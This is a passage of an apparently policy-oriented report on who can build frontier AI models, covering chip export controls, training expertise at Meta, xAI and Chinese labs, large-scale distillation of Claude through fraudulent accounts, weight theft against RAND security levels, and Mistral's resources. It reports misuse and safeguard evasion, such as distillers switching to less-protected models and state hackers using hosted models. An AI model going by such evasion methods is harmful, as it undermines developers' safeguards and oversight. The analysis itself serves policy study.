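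Kiselev thinks that weak property rights and the lack of independent courts explain Russia's position better than sanctions do. Russia wasn't at the frontier even before 2022, when it could still buy Nvidia's chips, which supports his view. But the government's later plans show that it wanted far more hardware than it got. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a project for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, and Bryanski's report suggests that none yet exists. In an interview relayed in vc.ru's *Зампред «Сбера» Александр Ведяхин*, Sber's deputy head said that sanctions limit Russia's computing power and that the gap will probably grow. Sber has an interest in blaming sanctions, but its failed search for chips in China supports the complaint. Russia's institutions would probably have kept it behind the leaders even without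 sanctions, but the chip shortage probably now keeps it further behind than China.

### Iran and North Korea

Kiselev's argument also fits Iran. Sanctions gave Iranian technology companies a protected market in the 2010s, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly until members of the elite seized the businesses. Some Iranian universities do AI research. Iran's Simorgh supercomputer opened in 2021 with an announced speed of about half a petaflop, which one or two servers with eight H100s each could match. But Simorgh is an old general-purpose machine, so its speed is a poor guide to how many AI chips Iran has now.

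Evidence about North Korea is thinner still. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim traced the country's AI research through published papers, some written with scientists in China, on subjects including war games and nuclear reactor safety. The papers show researchers' interests and some skill, but not how much hardware the country has. Money may not be the main obstacle. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for twice the chip time of Grok 4's final training run, but no large cloud company could openly take North Korea as a customer.

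Both countries have still used American models. Google's threat intelligence team reported in January 2025 that Iranian hacking groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it tracked. They used it to research defence organisations and software flaws and to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Google found that Gemini made the groups more productive but saw no new kinds of attack. In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian influence operation had used to write articles and comments about the US election, most of which attracted little attention.

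North Korea has used hosted models to earn money. Its government places workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and takes their wages. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers were using Claude to pass interviews and do the work, although some could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. The regime had previously trained people for years to do these jobs. Claude partly made up for the skills they lacked, and using it required little more than a laptop and an account.

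Compute controls thus appear to help keep Russia from training a frontier model. Iran and North Korea are weaker evidence that the controls work, because they might have lacked the engineers and customers even with unrestricted access to chips. The controls don't prevent any of these states from downloading an open model, and companies that host models have to find and close each disguised account. Even the barrier to training depends partly on China. If Huawei's output outgrew Chinese demand and Beijing were willing to risk American sanctions, Russia could buy in bulk the chips it now obtains in small lots.

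## Training expertise: Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories

Even if Russia could buy chips in bulk, it would still need people who know how to train a large model on them. Meta had hundreds of thousands of advanced chips when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the models disappointed most outside testers.

### What a training team knows

A team starts by choosing the training data. It filters text from the web, removes duplicates and decides how much code, mathematics and foreign-language text to add. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports a final mixture of about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta compared mixtures by training small models on them and using the results to predict how a large model would perform.

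Teams rely on such predictions because nobody can afford to repeat a $100 million run until it works. They fit a curve to the results of small runs, often L = a × Cᵇ + c, where L is the model's error when it predicts text, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute grows, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says the company predicted the finished model's error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. If GPT-4 took $30 million of chip time, the largest of those runs cost about $3,000. The formula is public, but it works only if the team adjusts many settings correctly as the model grows. It also predicts only average error, which doesn't tell the team whether the model will be good at writing software.

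During the main run, thousands of chips work in step, and one fault can stop them all. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware. Meta's software regularly saved the model's state and usually restarted the run automatically, so the chips spent over 90% of the time on useful training. A team without such software would lose much of its computing power.

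Some failures are harder to diagnose. A model's error can suddenly rise during training, and the cause might be bad data, a poor setting, rounding errors or a chip that returns wrong numbers. The logbook Meta published in 2022 for an earlier model, OPT-175B, shows that its engineers often responded by returning to a saved copy and resuming with smaller adjustments at each step. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, traced one such instability to values inside the network that kept growing. It published a fix that shrinks the responsible weights when those values pass a threshold, and reports that its Kimi K2 model then trained without any sudden jumps in error.

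The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Someone has to build the tasks and the scoring programs. In GRPO, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the model answers each question several times and learns from the differences between the scores, so it learns nothing when the answers are all wrong or all right. With eight answers per question, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will get all eight wrong in about two-thirds of cases (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The team therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time. It also needs scoring programs that the model can't trick.

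### Published methods and private experience

Much of this expertise has been published. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their designs and training methods at length. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which have up to 32 billion weights. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, a set of programs that trains a very small chatbot in about four hours on eight H100s for roughly $100. An individual can learn the basic training process from nanochat.

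Good ideas also spread quickly, and rivals who know that something works can see where to spend their effort. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, traces the spread of a more efficient way for models to handle long texts, which academics did much to develop. The method appeared in late 2024, and by mid-2026 related designs were in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other large models. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute.

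Companies rarely publish their exact data, their reinforcement-learning tasks or a full record of what failed. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did not disclose the architecture, training data or methods of its latest model at the time. Most of this information could easily be written down, unlike the hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. A company could describe its data mixture in an afternoon but chooses not to. Other knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to judge whether an odd curve on the third day of an expensive training run justifies stopping it. Researchers take both kinds of knowledge with them when they change jobs, so laboratories pay a great deal for one another's staff.

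### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta claimed that Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized version, beat leading models from OpenAI and Google. It then scored in the middle or worse on almost every independent test, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the "results were fudged a little bit". Meta had tuned special versions for well-known tests and released different ones to the public.

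A lack of computing power doesn't explain the result. The table's estimates of training compute use the developers' published figures and assume the usual six operations per active weight per token.

| Model | Release | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
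| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The three runs were similar in size, and Meta also used Behemoth, a much larger model it never released, to help train Maverick. Yet Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Maverick below DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3. Maverick takes less compute to run because it uses fewer weights for each token, so the comparison is a little unfair to Meta. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that Meta would own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

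Zuckerberg responded by buying expertise. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Williams cites a report that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million. OpenAI lost several people to Meta, and its head of research compared the experience to a burglary at home. Meta's recruits numbered more than 50 by August.

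The new team's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Meta had delayed it because it did worse than rivals' models in internal tests. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis' overall index but was weaker at long office tasks. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,427 points on one test of such tasks, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* relays a Financial Times report that Meta's staff still preferred Anthropic's Claude for programming. Some insiders also said that Muse Spark used code and data from Llama 4, the old team's model.

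Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* claims that the new methods match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. This estimate is based on a curve fitted to small models, and no one outside Meta has checked it. Maverick took 2.38 million H100-hours by Meta's count, or about $4.8 million at $2 an hour, so matching it might now cost under $500,000. A criminal group with $1 million could afford that, but it would not have the methods, which Meta hasn't published and which took an expensive team nine months to develop.

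In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says can compete with the best models available. *小扎发布神秘西瓜模型，跑分媲美Opus 5.5，口碑却一言难尽* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the model's stronger version ranked in the top three on several of Artificial Analysis' tests of office and agent tasks. The article's headline suggests that users' opinions were mixed. In April, Williams doubted that any amount of money would buy Meta first-rate skill in the later stages of training. The new results are some evidence against this, because agent tasks depend heavily on those stages. But he also warned that Meta is good at raising test scores, and that warning still applies to these results.

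Meta went from an embarrassing failure to somewhere near the front within 16 months of the Scale AI deal. Nobody can say how much the hiring alone achieved, because Meta changed its methods and computing power at the same time. It trained Muse Wonder in a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt.

### xAI's quick start

xAI had no chips and no model when Elon Musk founded it in 2023. He recruited eleven co-founders, among them researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of Toronto. In 2024 the company filled a former appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, which it says took 122 days. Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 4 model first in July 2025, about two years after the company announced itself.

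Training Grok 4 took roughly 170 times as much compute as training Kimi K2, which was released the same month. If xAI was using more chips to make up for weaker algorithms, as some observers suspect, then a company that hires a team and builds a giant cluster can reach the frontier quickly, but at great expense. About half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, yet Lambert still ranked the company fourth in the world that July, two places above Meta. The ranking is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a company can keep its skills after the people who brought them leave, provided those people had time to train others.

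### DeepSeek and Moonshot with fewer chips

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek reports that the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million in chip time, excluding experiments and salaries. Epoch AI estimates that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.

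DeepSeek hired mostly young people from Chinese universities. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind its papers had never studied or worked outside China. China can evidently train such staff itself. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek pays junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which, adjusted for prices, is about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay.

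Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University. Lambert visited the company and thought its culture was unusually good. He joked with its researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with, which shocked them. Yet in July 2026 he judged Kimi K3 a true frontier model.

Moonshot says K3's design and training methods turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did a year earlier. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every nine months, close to the 8.4 months Kembery cites for the whole field. On this evidence, Moonshot is improving about as fast as the rest of the field, which is impressive for a company with so few chips but would not be enough to overtake richer rivals.

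In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI doubts that skill can close the gap. A laboratory with less compute must test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models. A shortage of compute can also encourage inventive methods, as at DeepSeek, but richer laboratories can learn those methods from DeepSeek's papers. Most of the biggest advances, including the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

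Lambert gives the Chinese teams more credit. He thinks they get much more out of their money, partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing. He also thinks copying American models' outputs contributed relatively little to K3. Epoch AI's assessment, published three months before K3, looks somewhat too pessimistic now that K3 has come so close to the frontier. But outsiders don't know how much compute Moonshot had. If it trained K3 on rented Nvidia servers in Thailand, as a White House official alleged, its compute disadvantage may have been smaller than it looked.

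### Who can assemble a team

Major states and rich companies can advertise jobs, offer visas or high pay, and wait for new staff to learn. Meta and xAI show that building expertise this way can take as little as two years if enough experienced people are willing to move. Russia lost expertise because its experienced people were willing to leave. A mid-sized firm can't match an offer of $250 million, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that such a firm can do well with talented beginners and a few good leaders.

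A covert group would find it much harder to hire experts. With $1 million, it could pay fewer than three junior researchers for a year at American rates, with nothing left for chips. Anyone with the right experience already has a well-paid, legitimate job. Recruiting in secret is as hard as it would be for a nuclear plot, and an arrest can remove half the team at once.

The group also has little room for mistakes. If it spent the whole $1 million on compute and split it in the same proportions as the developers Denain and Wu studied, only about $100,000 to $230,000 would go to the final run. Developers gain experience largely from failed experiments, which the group can't afford.

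Most such groups, though, cannot afford the compute for frontier training, whether or not they have the expertise. A shortage of skill matters more to actors that can pay for the chips, such as an oil-rich state or a large company new to the field. It will matter more to small groups as training gets cheaper. Adapting an existing model takes much less skill, since much of the necessary code is free.

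### Linwei Ding and the theft of know-how

A laboratory could also try to steal documents instead of hiring experts. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model.

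Meanwhile, Ding was working for himself in China. Within weeks of his first uploads, a Beijing start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentions Google's platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An intern scanned Ding's badge at Google so that he would appear to be in the office. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after they began.

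In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

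In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies. It says one of them, MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, funded Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

Zhisuan developed software for training AI models but has not become a notable developer of models. That may be because documents are a poor substitute for a team, because designs built around Google's own chips are of limited use to a company that can't buy them, or because prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, before his company had much time. A.Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs were far more useful to Pakistan, which had a state programme to work on them for years. A large Chinese laboratory could probably have made better use of Google's files than a new start-up, and a criminal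 group could have done almost nothing with them.

Meta's hiring spree shows how hard it is to keep know-how in one place. Ding committed a crime by taking files, but researchers who left OpenAI for Meta could legally take years of experience with them, which was probably more useful than the files.

### How far AI can replace the team

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a newcomer needs fewer researchers. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software. In September it said Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it, and they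 had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Both companies measured AI working alongside some of the best researchers in the field. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such researchers. It took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

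The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that needed human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' judgement was the main problem. They began with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the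 same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the criticisms were specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain two such low scores. Models released since then may do better.

The result is less reassuring than the rejections suggest, because a latecomer doesn't need original research if others have published the method, and it can check its progress against known test scores. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure of this kind, and they say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Engineering help is also cheap. The $3,000 allowance for one project is about a tenth of a month's pay for a junior researcher at OpenAI.

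But these agents worked on small experiments, some of them on three A100s. Nobody tested whether they could keep thousands of chips running for three months or notice early that a $100 million run was going wrong. The agents often abandoned good ideas and defended bad ones, which would be expensive at that scale, and a novice might not recognise the mistake. AI probably helps a small, competent team do the work of a larger one, which mainly benefits mid-sized firms and smaller states. A covert group with one real expert would also gain, because it would need to recruit fewer people, but it would still need money for chips.

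## Data and copying: distillation and stolen weights

A team that has chips and experience still needs data to train on. Some of it is free to anyone, but some exists only inside companies that already have millions of users. A developer that can't get the data it wants may instead copy the results of someone else's training by collecting a rival model's answers or stealing its weights.

### Which data is scarce

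| Kind of data | Who can get it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone | Free, apart from storage and filtering |
| Licensed collections, such as news archives and forums | Firms and states that can sign contracts | Tens of millions of dollars a year for a large one |
| Expert-written examples | Anyone who can openly hire professionals | About $200 each, or $2 million for 10,000 |
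| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Well-funded developers | A large part of data budgets that reach $1 billion |
| User records | Companies with popular products, and whoever buys their logs | The cost of running the product |
| Restricted scientific data | Approved researchers, and states with their own laboratories | Often not for sale |

Anyone can get enough public text to train a large model. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a filtered collection of web pages that fits on a few large hard drives. It has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The supply of public text may eventually limit the biggest developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's usable stock was around 300 trillion tokens, and Meta used 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick alone.

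Copyright is an unusual barrier because it most restricts large, legitimate companies. Google reportedly pays the forum Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts. Such prices matter less to anyone willing to use pirated copies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, but authors would find it hard to sue a criminal group in hiding.

The $200 for an expert-written example assumes two hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. Reinforcement-learning tasks can cost much more because each one also needs a scoring program. Interconnects reports that an emerging Chinese industry supplies such data but is far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets.

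Companies with popular products collect real requests as a by-product, while a newcomer must first attract users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi may have extended a free trial of one of its models partly to gather developers' requests. Some resellers of AI access also save and sell their customers' conversations.

### How a rival's model becomes a data source

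Distillation can replace much of the expensive data with a rival's answers. The developer starts with its own model, the student, and chooses a skill to improve. It collects questions that exercise the skill, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's code to see whether it works. Finally, it fine-tunes the student on the rest. For each answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

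loss = −Σ log p(next token | question, answer so far),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Strictly speaking, as Epoch AI notes, distillation meant learning from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible tokens, which contain more information. A rival who uses a hosted model usually has to make do with the text.

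The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

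At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a 5,000-token answer costs five cents, compared with $200 for the expert's answer. The customer pays mainly for the computation used to produce the answer, although the developer spent heavily to make it good. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic therefore tries to keep Claude's full reasoning from its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

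### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

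In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September Anthropic was claiming much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
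| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek collected some of these exchanges by secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and keeping the exchanges as training data. The customers included someone who was probably linked to the Chinese army and someone who worked with data from a Russian defence agency.

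Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind these claims. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in the matter. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in February. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their judgement that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not claim it directed them.

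None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence", in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one has done so openly. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to do this, because Kimi K2.5 has open weights.

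Developers have responded by checking identities more strictly, using software to look for coordinated requests, and warning one another. These defences can lead a distiller to switch to a less protected model. Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. One developer's refusal to supply a distiller is a weak chokepoint if its competitors sell models that are nearly as good.

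The US government moved more slowly. A White House memo in April promised to share information with developers and help them coordinate, which Lawfare called underwhelming. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. The September advisory suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers without knowing it.

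### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Anthropic's position is close to the official's, and it argues that Chinese progress is therefore not evidence that export controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

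Training a model on copied answers takes little compute. If an exchange contains 10,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Training a model that uses 32 billion weights per token on that much text takes 6 × 32 billion × 130 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $36,000 at the first section's prices. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $1.3 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

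Distillers need chips mostly to build the student model in the first place. Epoch AI compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test. The Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A student that is too small can't learn everything its teacher can do. Distilled models may also do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. To get reliable reasoning across many kinds of tasks, a developer probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

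However, distillation can save a lot of compute when done well. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for distillation's contribution, because the training process included other improvements. This fits Epoch's broader guess that distillation reduces compute severalfold.

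Kimi K3 is the hardest case to judge. Nathan Lambert thinks copying contributed little, but he based this on K3's results and published design, not on records of what Moonshot did. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K2 and K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and K3 appeared on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last few weeks of K3's training. Moonshot could have collected answers from older models for much longer.

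Later delays are some of the best evidence that distillation mattered, since losing a data source slows only a developer that relied on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, cites anonymous sources familiar with the companies who say new safeguards have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. US limits on rented chips now threaten further delays, which will make the effects of the safeguards and the chip limits hard to separate. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 but still released GLM-5.4 that month.

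In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow smaller updates, which depend on post-training, and compute limits to slow the large initial training runs behind flagship models. This distinction between stages of training explains much of the disagreement. Distillation probably helps Chinese laboratories match a new skill in American models within months, but it explains much less about how they build models large and capable enough to learn that skill.

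### Why distillation favours larger actors

An individual can afford small-scale distillation. If the Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers had 5,000 tokens each, they would cost about $250 at the illustrative price. The 4 billion tokens that can pass on R1's skills would cost $40,000, which is too much for an individual with $10,000 but not for a criminal group with $1 million.

Larger campaigns attract attention. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account. A company can assign staff to replace accounts as Anthropic closes them and to check the answers. Criminals also have experience with false accounts, but they would need people who can use the data to improve a model.

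Individuals would have little reason to distil a frontier model themselves, because DeepSeek has published Qwen models trained on R1's outputs that anyone can download for free. The larger risk is that a company distils a frontier model and releases the copy. Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to such a copy, and that its own experiments found gains in biological and cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. An outside test of that finding would help, because it implies that blocking dangerous questions does not stop a distiller from copying dangerous skills.

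### Stealing the weights

Stolen weights give a thief the whole model, while distillation copies only some of its skills. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, divides potential thieves into five levels and matches each to a level of security that should stop it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Security needed |
|---|---|---|---|
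| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Lone professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good commercial security throughout the company |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few staff with access, defences against insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated, specially hardened systems |
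| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Protection that no company could buy in 2024 |

An individual's budget of $10,000 corresponds to level 2, and a criminal group's budget of $1 million corresponds to level 3. RAND thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

The developers' published claims fall well short of that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard should keep out criminal groups, terrorist organisations and most other attackers without a state behind them. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, which places it close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale, recommending level 2 for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks and level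 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are the companies' own descriptions and targets, and outsiders have published little to confirm them.

If the claims are accurate, security stops small actors from stealing weights but only makes theft more expensive for the strongest states. A level 4 operation costs up to $10 million, only about 2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Theft would suit North Korea particularly well, because it has skilled hackers and probably little hardware, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

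The best-known leaks required much less skill. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and after the leak anyone could download the model. A state that steals weights would probably keep them secret, so the theft would not help criminals unless the state let the weights leak.

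### Restricting pathogen data

In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield proposed in the journal *Science* that most biological data should stay open, but that researchers should need approval to use a small, high-risk part. They were mainly concerned about new laboratory data that links changes in a pathogen to how easily it spreads or how severe a disease it causes, because AI models trained on such data might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

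Critics object that vaccine developers and public health laboratories need the same data, and that approval could be slow, especially for scientists in poorer countries. In January 2020, open publication of the coronavirus genome let vaccine work start within days. Restrictions also can't recall data that is already public, so a user could add back what a developer had left out of a model. Restrictions would be more effective for measurements nobody has made yet. An individual could not easily repeat the experiments that produced restricted data, but a state with its own high-containment laboratories could.

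## Mistral and national model projects: mid-sized firms and smaller states

Many companies and governments want their own AI models for ordinary commercial and political reasons and face no sanctions or export bans. Mistral, a Paris company that sells AI to European industry, shows how far such a developer can get. It buys chips legally, employs experienced researchers and has more money than most developers outside the United States and China.

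### Mistral's money, chips and models

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the other two had worked on the first Llama model at Meta, so the company began with the kind of experience that Meta later paid heavily to recruit. Wikipedia's *Mistral AI* lists 350 employees for 2025, though the company has probably grown since.

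In 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, bought 11% of Mistral for €1.3 billion. In September 2026 investors led by Samsung added €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet* reports that the company expects annual recurring revenue to exceed $1 billion this year. In the first section, a mid-sized firm had $100 million to spend on AI, so Mistral is at the very rich end of that class, and anything it can't afford is also too expensive for the others.

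Mistral trained its previous flagship model, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. For Large 4 it used 3,800 newer Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If each of these is as fast as about 2.3 H100s, together they match about 8,600 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training took.

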